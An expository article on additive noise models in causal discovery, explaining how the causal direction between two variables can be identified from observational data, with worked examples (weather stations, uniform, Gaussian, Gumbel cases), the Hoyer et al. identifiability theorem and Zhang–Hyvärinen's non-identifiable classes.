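# Additive noise models: finding the causal direction and estimating conditionals when distributions change

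## Cause, effect and what a joint distribution leaves open

In an additive noise model, the effect equals some function of the cause plus random noise that is independent of the cause. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use these models to infer from passive measurements of two variables which one is the cause, and to work out how predictions should change once part of the system has changed.

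The usual first example comes from *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014), which plots altitude against mean temperature from 1961 to 1990 for 349 German weather stations. The altitudes run from sea level to 2960 metres, and temperature falls by roughly one degree for every 100 metres. Suppose the axis labels were removed and we had to decide whether the horizontal variable causes the vertical one or the other way round. With the labels, we can easily tell that altitude affects temperature, because a balloon that lifts a thermometer carries it into colder air, whereas a heater next to the thermometer doesn't change the height of the ground. But this reasoning relies on physical knowledge that the 349 pairs of numbers don't contain.

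### Observing a value and setting it

Write C for the cause and E for the effect. The joint distribution P(C, E) gives the probability of every combination of values, and passive measurements can reveal nothing beyond it, however many there are. The marginal distribution P(C) describes the cause by itself; one obtains it by summing or integrating the joint distribution over all values of E. A conditional distribution describes one variable among the cases where the other has a particular value, for instance the temperatures of stations at 500 metres. P(E|C), the effect given the cause, is the causal conditional, and P(C|E), the cause given the effect, is the anticausal conditional. The joint distribution factors through either of them:

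P(C, E) = P(C) P(E|C) = P(E) P(C|E)

Both equalities hold for any two variables, so they don't show which factorisation describes how the data were generated.

None of these distributions directly describes an intervention, in which something outside the system forces a variable to take some value and leaves the rest of the system alone. Setting C to the value c is written do(c). Mooij and colleagues define C as a cause of E if the distribution of E under do(c) differs from the one under do(c′) for some pair of values c and c′.

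Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, give a numerical example of the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Altitude and temperature are jointly Gaussian with means of 1000 metres and 10 degrees, variances of 300 and 1, and a covariance of −15. (These toy numbers make temperature drop a degree every 20 metres, about five times the real rate.) Setting the altitude to a metres gives temperature a mean of (1200 − a)/20 and a variance of 1/4, the same as among places observed at a metres. Setting the temperature to any value has no effect on altitude, which keeps its mean of 1000 and variance of 300. Observing the temperature does give information about altitude. By the standard Gaussian formulas, places observed at 12 degrees have a mean altitude of 970 metres and a variance of 75.

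A structural causal model adds this missing information to the probabilities. For two variables it consists of a distribution for C and an assignment

E = φ(C, N)

in which N is a noise variable, independent of C, that stands for everything else that influences E. The notation follows Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. The function φ and the distribution of N together determine P(E|C), and they make up the mechanism that turns cause into effect. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, read the equals sign as an instruction to compute E from C and N, like a line in a computer program, and not as an equation that one may solve for C.

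We sample from the model by drawing C and N separately and evaluating φ. An intervention on the effect replaces the assignment for E with, for example, E = 4, and keeps the line that generates C, so the distribution of C doesn't change. Peters and colleagues give the example of tooth whitening, which doesn't affect a person's smoking habits. An intervention on the cause replaces the distribution of C and keeps φ and N. Instead of fixing a variable to a single value, a "soft" intervention may draw C from a new distribution, or keep φ and change only the noise.

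### What independence tests can decide

Many methods of causal discovery, the inference of causal structure from data, look for conditional independences. For example, consider whether a car's battery is empty, whether its starter is broken, and whether the car starts. Across all cars, the two faults are independent of each other, and each is associated with failure to start. Among cars that fail to start, however, the faults are dependent, because a broken starter is much more likely if the battery is good. Barring hidden common causes and accidental cancellations, this pattern arises only if both faults cause the failure. But several causal graphs can share the same pattern of independences, and then these tests can only narrow the answer down to that group, called the Markov equivalence class.

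With only two variables, C and E, there is no third variable to condition on. The only test left is whether C and E are independent, and they will normally be dependent whether C causes E or E causes C. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026) states that methods based on conditional independence provide no information in the purely bivariate setting. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) makes the same point by placing both directions in one equivalence class.

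According to Brogueira and Figueiredo, the joint distribution of two variables leaves the causal direction open when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In exchangeable data more generally, the order of the observations is irrelevant, but an unknown shared parameter can make them dependent on one another. Such data can contain independences across observations that distinguish the two directions. A single sample of independent draws has no such structure, and most work on cause-effect pairs addresses this kind of sample.

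### A model in each direction

If φ is unrestricted in the assignment E = φ(C, N), the joint distribution P(C, E) is not enough to determine which variable is the cause. Peters and colleagues prove that for every joint distribution of two real-valued variables, some structural causal model from the first variable to the second generates it. Because the labels are arbitrary, some model from the second to the first generates it too.

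The proof builds the noise out of the conditional distribution. It is simplest when the joint density is positive everywhere. For each value c, let F(e|c) be the conditional distribution function, that is, the probability that E is at most e when C = c. Then define

N = F(E|C)

For a weather station, N is its temperature percentile among stations at the same altitude, so a station with N = 0.9 is warmer than nine tenths of them. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every altitude, so N is uniformly distributed and independent of C. The function φ(c, n) gives the temperature at percentile n for altitude c, which is formally the inverse of F(·|c) at n. Then φ(C, N) equals E, and the model reproduces the joint distribution exactly.

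The same construction works with temperature treated as the cause. Let G(c|e) be the probability that altitude C is at most c when temperature E = e, and define M = G(C|E), a station's altitude percentile among stations that are equally warm. M is uniform at every temperature and hence independent of E, and altitude is a function of temperature and M. This second model generates the same scatter plot, but it implies that warming a place would lower its altitude. Mooij and colleagues note that when C is the cause, the model from C to E correctly describes both observations and the effects of interventions, while the model from E to C generally matches only the observations.

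Schölkopf and colleagues give an intuition for why the unrestricted model is so flexible. Suppose the noise takes finitely many values 1, …, v. Each value n can select its own function φₙ, and these functions may implement entirely different mechanisms. Any progress from a single sample therefore needs an assumption that limits what the noise can do. The additive noise model, E = φ(C) + N, assumes that the noise can only shift the output up or down. The need for extra assumptions is not peculiar to pairs of variables. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions for almost all structural causal models.

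### The linear Gaussian case

Even additive noise does not always help. Let C and N be independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

E = C + N

E then has variance 2, and its covariance with C is 1, so the best linear prediction of C from E is E/2. Call what remains M:

M = C − E/2 = (C − N)/2

The variance of M is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Its covariance with E is half the covariance of C − N with C + N, which comes to (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since M and E are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. So

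C = E/2 + M

with M independent of E, and this is again a linear model with additive Gaussian noise. The unit variances play no special part. Mooij and colleagues give the general formula: if E = αC + N with Gaussian C and N, the slope of the reversed model is α var(C) / (α² var(C) + var(N)).

The two models agree about everything that one can observe and disagree about interventions:

| Distribution in question | If C causes E | If E causes C |
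|---|---|---|
| E, where C happens to be 2 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 1 |
| C, where E happens to be 2 | mean 1, variance 1/2 | mean 1, variance 1/2 |
| E, after setting C to 2 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| C, after setting E to 2 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 1, variance 1/2 |

An experimenter could soon find out which model is right by setting C to 2 in a few dozen cases and averaging the resulting values of E. Observing C and E without intervening would not be enough to tell, even with a billion pairs. Peters and colleagues therefore describe causal learning as ill-posed on two levels. A finite sample never contains all the information about the distribution, as is usual in statistics, and even complete knowledge of the distribution usually does not determine the causal model.

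### Other sources of dependence

Two measured variables can be dependent for reasons other than one causing the other, but the standard treatment of cause-effect pairs excludes these by assumption.

There must be no hidden common cause, an assumption also called causal sufficiency. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and land area is a plausible cause of both. Peters and colleagues describe a gene whose activity correlates strongly with a trait. If the gene influences the trait, deleting it should change the trait drastically. If a third gene influences both, the deletion will not change the trait. The observed distributions can be identical in the two cases, so without causal knowledge we cannot predict what the deletion will do.

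The data must also be free of selection, meaning that whether a case was included did not depend on a common effect of the two variables. A mechanic who sees only cars that fail to start will find that empty batteries and broken starters are dependent, although neither causes the other.

Finally, there must be no feedback from E to C. Global temperature and sea ice violate this condition because warming melts ice, and the remaining ice reflects less sunlight, which leads to further warming. Feedback also complicates the formalism because two assignments that refer to each other may have no solution. For example, C = E + N₁ and E = C + N₂ together require N₁ = −N₂, which two independent noise variables with a joint density cannot satisfy.

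Mooij and colleagues use these three assumptions to justify making N independent of C. The assumptions are strong, and the weather station data do not quite meet them. Latitude is a plausible common cause of altitude and temperature, because Germany's mountains are all in the south. Mooij and colleagues reason that latitude should make altitude and temperature rise together. The records show the opposite, so they infer that the direct influence of altitude dominates. This is a good argument that the violation does little harm here, but the assumptions are still violated. In epidemiology and economics, the direction is often known beforehand, and the worry is whether a hidden common cause explains the dependence. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that methods for choosing between two directions can settle that question.

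### When the distribution changes

Causal direction also matters to people who only want to predict. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution P that produced the training data and the distribution P′ under which someone needs predictions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that meaningful prediction is not feasible without assumptions about the shift. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Austrians and Swiss may have founded their cities at different altitudes, so the distribution of altitude, P(C), differs between the countries, but the physics that produces temperature from altitude is the same in both. A model of temperature given altitude fitted in Austria can then carry over to Switzerland, whereas a model of altitude given temperature will generally need correcting. Which conditional to keep therefore depends on which variable is the cause, provided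 that a change in the distribution of the cause gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism.

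## How additive noise makes the two directions differ

Because an unrestricted assignment E = φ(C, N) fits any joint distribution in either direction, finding the cause requires a narrower model. As Mooij and colleagues define it, the additive noise model consists of a density for C, a density with a finite mean for N, and a function φ, such that C and N are independent and

E = φ(C) + N

Write q for the density of N. The causal conditional then has the density

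p(e|c) = q(e − φ(c))

The value c affects the effect only through φ(c), so changing c shifts the distribution of the effect without altering its shape. Suppose the temperatures at the middle 80% of weather stations at 500 metres span 3 degrees. If temperature follows an additive noise model, the middle 80% at 2000 metres also span 3 degrees, and any skew towards warm or cold stations is the same at both altitudes.

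The general model E = φ(C, N) has no such requirement. Under it, temperatures could vary widely on mountains and hardly at all near the coast. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes an intermediate case, the location-scale model E = φ(C) + s(C)N, in which a positive function s scales the noise according to the cause. The additive noise model is the special case where s is constant. In that case, φ can be any reasonable function, so the average of E can change with C in almost any way, but the distribution of E around that average stays the same.

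A backward model has the form C = g(E) + M, with M independent of E. It exists only if the anticausal conditional P(C|E) also shifts without changing shape as E varies. Nothing in the forward model implies this, and it is usually false. The causal direction is identifiable if the joint distribution has an additive noise model in only one direction.

### Checking one function instead of all of them

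To rule out a backward model, it looks as if we would have to rule out every possible function g. A short lemma from Mooij and colleagues makes this unnecessary. Let m(c) be the mean of E among the cases with C = c, and assume that this mean exists for every c. Then the joint distribution admits an additive noise model from C to E if and only if the residual

R = E − m(C)

has a finite mean and is independent of C.

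For the proof, suppose first that E = φ(C) + N with N independent of C, and let k be the mean of N. N has mean k at every value of C, so m(c) = φ(c) + k. Subtracting m(C) from E gives R = N − k, which is independent of C because N is. Conversely, suppose that R is independent of C. Then E = m(C) + R is an additive noise model, with m as the function and R as the noise.

If the residual around the conditional mean depends on the predictor, no other function of the predictor will leave an independent residual. The lemma also applies with C and E exchanged. With a finite sample, one estimates the conditional mean m by regression and then tests whether the residuals depend on the predictor.

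The lemma requires the whole distribution of the residual R, including its spread and skew, to be the same at every value of C. Zero correlation between R and C is not enough, because R has mean zero at every value of C by construction. It is therefore uncorrelated with C for any joint distribution with finite variances.

### Uniform cause and noise

Let C and N be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let E = C + N. In the forward direction the residual is N, which is uniform on an interval of width 2 at every value of C.

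For the backward direction, we condition on E = e. Both C and N = e − C must lie between −1 and 1, so C must also lie between e − 1 and e + 1. The joint density is constant wherever both conditions hold, so C is uniform on the overlap of the two intervals. The overlap runs from e − 1 to 1 for positive e, and from −1 to e + 1 for negative e. In both cases its width is 2 − |e| and its midpoint is e/2.

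| Value of E | Possible values of C | Width | Residual C − E/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

The mean of C given E is E/2, and the residual around it is four times as wide at E = 0 as at E = 1.5. The residual therefore depends on E, so by the lemma no backward additive noise model exists, linear or nonlinear.

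The regression line C = E/2 is the same as in the example with Gaussian C and N, where a backward model exists. If we widen the uniform distributions to [−√3, √3], so that C and N have variance 1, every mean, variance and covariance also matches the Gaussian example. A method that uses only these quantities cannot distinguish the two examples, although the direction is identifiable only in the uniform one.

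### LiNGAM: linear functions without Gaussian noise

The uniform example belongs to a class of models called LiNGAM, which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues named in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2006). In these models, the variables have a causal order without feedback, each variable is a linear function of earlier ones plus a noise term, and the noise terms are independent, continuous and non-Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the joint distribution determines the whole causal structure, including the coefficients. At the time, most work on linear models assumed Gaussian noise, for which the covariance matrix contains everything one can learn from observation.

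For two variables, the result follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved independently in the 1950s. Take two weighted sums of the same independent random variables. If the sums are independent of each other, then every variable that has a nonzero weight in both of them is Gaussian. Now let E = αC + N with α ≠ 0, and try a linear backward model with slope β. Its residual is

M = C − βE = (1 − αβ)C − βN

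E and M are both weighted sums of C and N. If all the weights are nonzero, M can be independent of E only if C and N are both Gaussian. If one of M's weights is zero, M is either C (when β = 0) or −βN (when αβ = 1), and E depends on each of these. A linear backward model is therefore ruled out if either the cause or the noise is non-Gaussian.

Shimizu and colleagues estimate the structure by independent component analysis, which recovers independent non-Gaussian sources from their linear mixtures. In the two-variable case, the sources are C and N = E − αC. The analysis finds the weights that turn the measured variables back into sources, but it does not determine the sources' order or scale. One source has zero weight on E, and the other has nonzero weight on both variables. The zero identifies E as the effect, because only the cause is itself a source. The technique fails when the sources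 are Gaussian, because many different mixtures then produce the same covariance matrix and hence the same joint density.

LiNGAM is still in use. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) adapts it to small samples and relies on the same argument from Darmois and Skitovich. LiNGAM's main limitation is that it assumes linearity. Ni also points out that when the noise is close to Gaussian, a finite sample provides little information about direction, even if all the assumptions hold exactly.

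### A curved function with Gaussian noise

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, showed that a nonlinear function can take over the role of non-Gaussian noise. One of their illustrations uses a Gaussian cause, Gaussian noise and

φ(c) = c + c³

Let C and N have mean 0 and variance 1. In the forward direction, E given C = c is Gaussian with variance 1 for every c.

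In the backward direction, the spread of C given E depends on the slope of φ, which is φ′(c) = 1 + 3c². The slope is 1 at c = 0 and 13 at c = 2. Where φ is steep, noise of ordinary size corresponds to a small difference in the cause. If E = 10, C is probably close to 2, because 2 + 2³ = 10, and its standard deviation is only about 0.08. If E = 0, the standard deviation of C is about 0.45. A backward additive noise model would need the same standard deviation at every value of E, so no such model exists here.

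This function is strictly increasing, so each value of φ(C) comes from exactly one value of C. Friedman and Nachman had already pointed out that non-invertible functions can give clues to the causal direction. Hoyer and colleagues later found that almost any nonlinear function can, invertible or not.

### The equation that a reversible model must satisfy

The theorem of Hoyer and colleagues gives a condition that φ, the noise and the cause must satisfy if a backward model also exists. It assumes that all densities are strictly positive and that all the functions, including the densities, are three times differentiable.

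Take logarithms, so that products of densities become sums. Let ξ(c) be the log density of the cause, ν(n) the log density of the noise, and L(c, e) the log of the joint density. The forward model gives

L(c, e) = ξ(c) + ν(e − φ(c))

Suppose that a backward model C = g(E) + M also holds, and let η and μ be the log densities of E and M. Then

L(c, e) = η(e) + μ(c − g(e))

Differentiating this second expression twice with respect to c removes η and leaves

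∂²L/∂c² = μ″(c − g(e))

Differentiating once with respect to c and once with respect to e gives almost the same thing:

∂²L/∂c∂e = −μ″(c − g(e)) g′(e)

Wherever the mixed derivative is nonzero, we can divide the first by the second. The factor μ″ cancels, and the ratio is −1/g′(e), which does not depend on c. Because L is the log of the observed joint density, we can compute this ratio without knowing g or μ.

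Two examples show how the criterion works. In the linear Gaussian model E = C + N with unit variances, L is −c²/2 − (e − c)²/2 plus a constant. Its second derivative in c is −2 and its mixed derivative is 1, so the ratio is −2 everywhere. Setting −1/g′(e) = −2 gives g′(e) = 1/2, which is the slope of the backward model C = E/2 + M. For φ(c) = c + c³, again with unit variances, the mixed derivative is φ′(c) and the second derivative in c is

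−1 − φ′(c)² + (e − φ(c)) φ″(c)

At e = 2, the ratio is −2 for c = 0 and −17/4 for c = 1. The ratio depends on c, so no backward model of the required smoothness exists.

For the general result, compute the same ratio from the forward model. The two derivatives are

∂²L/∂c² = ξ″ + ν″(φ′)² − ν′φ″

∂²L/∂c∂e = −ν″φ′

If we differentiate their ratio with respect to c, set the result to zero and solve for ξ‴, we obtain

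ξ‴ = ξ″ (φ″/φ′ − ν‴φ′/ν″) − 2ν″φ″φ′ + ν′φ‴ + ν′ν‴φ″φ′/ν″ − ν′(φ″)²/φ′

Primes denote derivatives, evaluated at c for ξ and φ and at the noise value e − φ(c) for ν. If a backward model exists, the equation must hold at every pair (c, e) where ν″(e − φ(c)) φ′(c) is nonzero.

### Why reversible cases are rare

Think of φ and the noise distribution as given, and ask which distributions of the cause would make the model reversible. Fix one value of e. Everything in the equation except ξ is then a known function of c, and the equation has the form

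ξ‴(c) = G(c) ξ″(c) + H(c)

This is a first-order linear differential equation for ξ″, so the value of ξ″ at a single point c₀ determines ξ″ everywhere. Two more numbers, ξ(c₀) and ξ′(c₀), then determine ξ. The log densities that permit a backward model therefore lie in a three-dimensional space. This argument by Hoyer and colleagues requires that, for some e, ν″(e − φ(c)) φ′(c) is nonzero for all but countably many c.

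The set of all smooth log densities, by contrast, has infinitely many dimensions, because no finite list of numbers can specify one. A distribution for the cause chosen without regard to φ and the noise will almost never fall in the three-dimensional space. Three is also only an upper limit, because the density must integrate to one, which fixes one of the three numbers, and the same ξ must satisfy the equation for every other value of e.

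For example, if φ is linear and the noise is Gaussian, then φ″, φ‴ and ν‴ are all zero, and the equation reduces to ξ‴ = 0. Its solutions are the functions a + bc + dc², which form a three-dimensional space. The log densities among them are exactly those of Gaussian distributions, so a linear model with Gaussian noise is reversible only if the cause is Gaussian too.

"Rare" here means that the set of distributions is small, not that they seldom occur in practice. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) notes that even if an arbitrary model is identifiable, familiar ones may not be, such as the linear Gaussian model, which always has a backward model. This exception matters because linear Gaussian models have long been popular in econometrics, sociology and psychology.

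The assumption of positive densities also excludes some cases. Hoyer and colleagues describe a cause whose values fall into separate intervals, with φ constant on each, so that the function changes only where there are no data. If the distributions in that example are chosen to make the joint density symmetric in the two variables, a backward model exists. The uniform example violates the same assumption but is identifiable, as the direct calculation showed. The log density of Laplace noise consists of two straight lines meeting at a corner, so it is not smooth enough for the theorem, and ν″ = 0 everywhere except at the corner. The theorem does not cover models like these, but the lemma still applies.

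### Gaussian noise and any curvature

If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, Hoyer and colleagues obtain a much simpler result: a backward model exists only if φ is linear. Let the cause have variance τ² and the noise variance σ². Then ξ″ = −1/τ² and ν″ = −1/σ², while ξ‴ and ν‴ are zero. Multiplying the differential equation by φ′ and collecting terms gives

0 = φ″ (2(φ′)²/σ² − 1/τ²) + ν′ (φ′φ‴ − (φ″)²)

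This form also holds where φ′ is zero. For any c, we can choose e so that the noise e − φ(c) equals its mean. The log density of the noise peaks there, so ν′ = 0 and the second term disappears. Therefore, at every c, either φ″ = 0 or (φ′)² = σ²/(2τ²). Suppose φ″ is nonzero at some point. By continuity, it is nonzero on an interval around that point, so φ′ is constant on that interval. But then φ″ is zero there, a contradiction. Hence φ″ is zero everywhere and φ is a straight line.

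*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that a nonlinear function with Gaussian noise is enough to identify the causal direction, even if the cause is not Gaussian, provided that the cause's density is positive on the whole real line. A proof in *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) establishes the identifiability condition for Gaussian noise and any nonlinear function that is not constant on an interval.

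One can see the reason in the differential equation. When the noise is Gaussian, ν′ is the only part that changes with e, so its coefficient must vanish:

φ′φ‴ = (φ″)²

Only straight lines and exponential functions a·exp(bc) + d satisfy this. Inserting an exponential function into the rest of the equation and solving for ξ gives a log density of the cause that grows without bound in one direction. This is impossible for a probability density, so the exponential functions are ruled out as well.

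### Graphs with many variables

The definition extends directly to a causal graph without cycles. Each variable Xⱼ is a function of its direct causes, its parents in the graph, plus its own noise Nⱼ, and all the noise terms are independent of one another. One might expect that the graph is identifiable as long as every parent and child form an identifiable pair once we hold the child's other parents fixed. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables:

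X₁ = N₁

X₂ = f₂(X₁) + N₂

X₃ = f₃(X₁) + aX₂ + N₃

N₁ is uniform, and N₂ and N₃ are Gaussian. At any fixed value of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are both Gaussian and their relationship is linear, so we can reverse the arrow between them and still reproduce the joint distribution exactly. Because X₂ and X₃ are not Gaussian overall, the link between them can be mistaken for a linear non-Gaussian model, whose direction would be identifiable.

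Peters and colleagues therefore apply the two-variable condition to conditional distributions. Their requirement covers any parent of Xⱼ and any set S that contains the other parents of Xⱼ and possibly further variables that Xⱼ does not influence. For at least one value of S, the function with the other parents held fixed, the distribution of the chosen parent given that value of S, and the noise distribution must not together satisfy the differential equation. If this holds for every variable in the graph, and no function is constant in any of its arguments, the joint distribution determines the entire graph, not only its Markov equivalence class.

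The proof reduces the many-variable problem to the two-variable theorem. If two different graphs both fit, the arrow between some two variables must point in opposite directions in the two graphs. Conditioning on their remaining parents in both graphs leaves a pair with an additive noise model in each direction, which the condition excludes. The argument uses nothing specific to additive noise, so any other restriction that identifies the direction for pairs also extends to graphs. A simple sufficient condition is that all the noise is Gaussian and each function is nonlinear in every parent. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* also identifies a hypergraph that records which groups of causes act jointly on an effect.

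## Cases where the direction stays hidden, and the part invertibility plays

The differential equation of Hoyer and colleagues shows that reversible additive noise models are rare, but it is hard to tell from the equation whether a particular function and noise distribution are among the exceptions. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2009), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, worked out what the exceptions look like for a wider model that also allows for distortion in the measurement of the effect.

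### The post-nonlinear model

A post-nonlinear model has the form

E = ψ(φ(C) + N)

where N is independent of C and ψ is invertible. The outer function ψ might describe an instrument whose readings are not proportional to the quantity it measures. If ψ leaves its input unchanged, this is an additive noise model. If ψ is the exponential function, the effect is exp(φ(C)) multiplied by exp(N), so the noise grows in proportion to the effect, which additive noise does not allow. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), the post-nonlinear model and the location-scale model are the most general ones that are identifiable from observations alone.

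Suppose that a post-nonlinear model also fits backwards, so that C = χ(g(E) + M) with χ invertible and M independent of E. Undo both distortions by defining Z = ψ⁻¹(E) and T = χ⁻¹(C). Then

Z = h(T) + N, with h(t) = φ(χ(t))

T = k(Z) + M, with k(z) = g(ψ(z))

T and Z have an additive noise model in each direction. A reversible post-nonlinear model is therefore a reversible additive noise model with both variables nonlinearly transformed, so the same exceptions apply to both kinds of model.

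The wider model has more exceptions. One arises when φ(c) = c + c³, the noise is Gaussian, and the distribution of C makes φ(C) Gaussian. No backward additive noise model exists, because the noise is Gaussian and φ is nonlinear. But φ(C) and E are jointly Gaussian, so φ(C) = βE + M for some slope β and some M independent of E. Then C = φ⁻¹(βE + M), which is a backward post-nonlinear model. Someone who allows for distortion in both variables therefore can't tell the direction in this case.

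### The five classes

Zhang and Hyvärinen assume that the noise density is positive on the whole real line, that all densities and functions are three times differentiable, and that the product ν″h′ is zero only at isolated points, if anywhere (ν is again the log density of the noise). They rewrite the differential equation as a sum of four products, each a function of t times a function of the noise value. Equations of this type have three families of solutions. Zhang and Hyvärinen check each family and find that every valid solution falls into one of five classes.

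Besides the Gaussian distribution, the classes involve densities with exponential tails. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential tail looks like a straight line.

A density is log-mix-lin-exp, short for "log-mixed-linear-and-exponential", if its logarithm is

c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄

with c₁ < 0 and c₂c₃ > 0. One tail is exponential, and in the other the density falls off far faster than a Gaussian. The logarithm of a gamma-distributed variable has such a density, and so does the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of a year.

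A generalised mixture of two exponentials, such as the logistic distribution, has a density proportional to a power of c₁exp(c₂v) + c₃exp(c₄v). The logarithm of the density rises in a nearly straight line, bends smoothly and then falls in another nearly straight line.

The last two families are broader because they restrict only the tails of a density. A density is one-sided asymptotically exponential if the slope of its logarithm approaches a nonzero constant at one end, and two-sided if this happens at both ends.

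For additive noise models, the classes are:

| Class | Noise N | Cause C | Function φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | linear |
| II | log-mix-lin-exp | log-mix-lin-exp | linear |
| III | log-mix-lin-exp | one-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-mix-lin-exp | strictly monotone, with a slope that tends to 0 at one end |
| IV | log-mix-lin-exp | generalised mixture of two exponentials | as in III |
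| V | generalised mixture of two exponentials | two-sided asymptotically exponential | as in III |

For post-nonlinear models, the third column describes T and the fourth describes h. Since T is the cause on an unknown scale, knowing the distribution of C helps little, and the noise column is the most useful. The direction is identifiable if the noise is neither Gaussian, nor log-mix-lin-exp, nor a generalised mixture of two exponentials. Student t noise, a common choice for data with outliers, is in none of these families.

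A model can belong to one of the classes without being reversible. In class II, for instance, the parameters must also match exactly, as the next example shows.

### A straight line one way and a curve the other

Let C and N be independent, each with the Gumbel density exp(−x − exp(−x)), and let

E = −C + N

Because these distributions are not Gaussian, no linear backward model exists. Hoyer and colleagues nevertheless found a nonlinear one:

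C = log(1 + exp(−E)) + M

To check that M is independent of E, define A = exp(−C) and B = exp(−N). These are independent and exponentially distributed, like the waiting times for two events that each occur at a constant rate of one per hour. Substituting them gives

E = log(A/B)

M = C − log(1 + exp(−E)) = −log(A + B)

So E depends only on the ratio of the two waiting times, and M only on their total. The joint density of A and B, exp(−(a + b)), also depends only on the total. If the total is three hours, every way of dividing it between A and B is equally likely, and the same holds for any other total. The ratio is therefore independent of the total, and E is independent of M.

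The backward function log(1 + exp(−E)) is close to −E when E is strongly negative and close to 0 when E is large. E has a logistic distribution and M is log-mix-lin-exp, so the backward model is in class IV, while the forward model is in class II. (When Peters and colleagues restate the five classes, the cause and the noise have changed places in classes III to V. This must be a slip, because the backward model here fits only the original list.)

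This example also shows a risk of assuming linearity. A method that considers only linear functions will conclude that C causes E. If E actually causes C through the curved function, that conclusion is wrong, even though the linear model fits the data perfectly.

The direction stays hidden in this example only because the slope exactly matches the two distributions. Peters and colleagues consider E = aC + b + N with log-mix-lin-exp C and N. A backward model exists only if c₂ = −aγ₂, where c₂ is the coefficient inside the exponential for the cause and γ₂ is the one for the noise. Both coefficients are −1 for the Gumbel density above, so the slope a must be exactly −1. With a slope of −0.9 or +1, the direction is identifiable.

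The causal direction cannot be determined when a model exactly fits one of the non-identifiable cases, and it can still be hard to detect in a finite sample when the model nearly fits one. Zhang and Hyvärinen drew 2000 points from a class II model with h(t) = −t, distorted both variables, and used neural networks to fit a post-nonlinear model in each direction. Independence tests accepted both models. The same happened for a class V model, whose densities they had to compute numerically.

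### Invertible functions are not what makes the direction identifiable

In all five unidentifiable classes in the table, φ is linear or strictly monotone, and hence invertible, so invertibility does not make the direction identifiable. Under the conditions of the theorem, the direction is always identifiable when φ is not invertible.

Zhang and Hyvärinen prove that in post-nonlinear models, too, the direction can be identified when the function φ applied to the cause is not invertible. The direction stays hidden only in certain classes of models, and in all of them h(t) = φ(χ(t)) is invertible, as is χ. If φ takes the same value at two different values of the cause, then h takes the same value at the two corresponding values of t, so h is not invertible and the model belongs to none of these classes. A separate argument covers functions that are constant on an interval.

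Suppose, for example, that φ(c) = c², the noise is small, and C is spread evenly around zero. If E is near 4, then C is near 2 or −2, so the conditional distribution of C given E has two peaks. If E is near 0, it has one. A backward additive noise model would need this distribution to have the same shape at every value of E.

Invertible functions are usually identifiable as well. Hoyer and colleagues simulated E = C + bC³ + N with Gaussian C and N, using 100 data sets of 300 points for each value of b between −1 and 1. For positive b the function is strictly increasing, and so invertible, but their method still found the direction once b was far enough from zero. Near b = 0, the direction stayed hidden because the function was almost a straight line.

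Results on related problems may have encouraged the misreading. An earlier analysis by Zhang and Hyvärinen assumed an invertible φ because it relied on a theorem about separating distorted mixtures of independent sources. Under that theorem, the sources can be separated if at most one is Gaussian. Classes II to V are counterexamples, so the later paper corrected the theorem and dropped the assumption.

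Invertibility helps in the location-scale model with Gaussian noise, where the cause also affects the size of the noise. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020) finds two kinds of exception for this model, in which the direction stays hidden, and shows that neither can occur if the function is both invertible and nonlinear. One is the linear Gaussian model. In the other, the function is a ratio of two quadratics that approaches the same value at both ends, so it cannot be invertible. For additive noise, by contrast, the nonlinear exceptions are all monotone.

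Without noise, the causal direction is hard to find when the function is invertible. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) treats E = φ(C) as solvable when φ is not invertible, because C is then not a function of E, and focuses on the invertible case. In that case, each variable is an exact function of the other, so both residuals are zero and additive noise gives no information about the direction.

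### Two squares

The rule that a non-invertible φ reveals the direction depends on the theorem's conditions, especially that the noise has a positive density everywhere. In a numerical version of the counterexample from Hoyer and colleagues, let C be uniform on the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and let N be uniform between 0 and 1. Let φ be 0 on the first interval and 2 on the second, with any smooth connection between them.

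If C is in the first interval, E = N lies between 0 and 1. If C is in the second, E = 2 + N lies between 2 and 3. The joint distribution is uniform on two squares along the diagonal, and swapping C and E leaves it unchanged, so the backward model has the same function and noise distribution as the forward model. The direction is hidden even though φ is constant on each interval and so far from invertible.

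Hoyer and colleagues point out that the direction can stay hidden even when the densities and the function are differentiable arbitrarily many times. It stays hidden in this example because φ changes only between 1 and 2, where C never takes a value, and because the noise is too small to make the two groups of effects overlap. If we widen the noise to range from 0 to 2.5, an effect of 2.2 can come from either interval of causes, while an effect of 1 can come only from the first. The shape of P(C|E) then changes with E, and the direction becomes identifiable.

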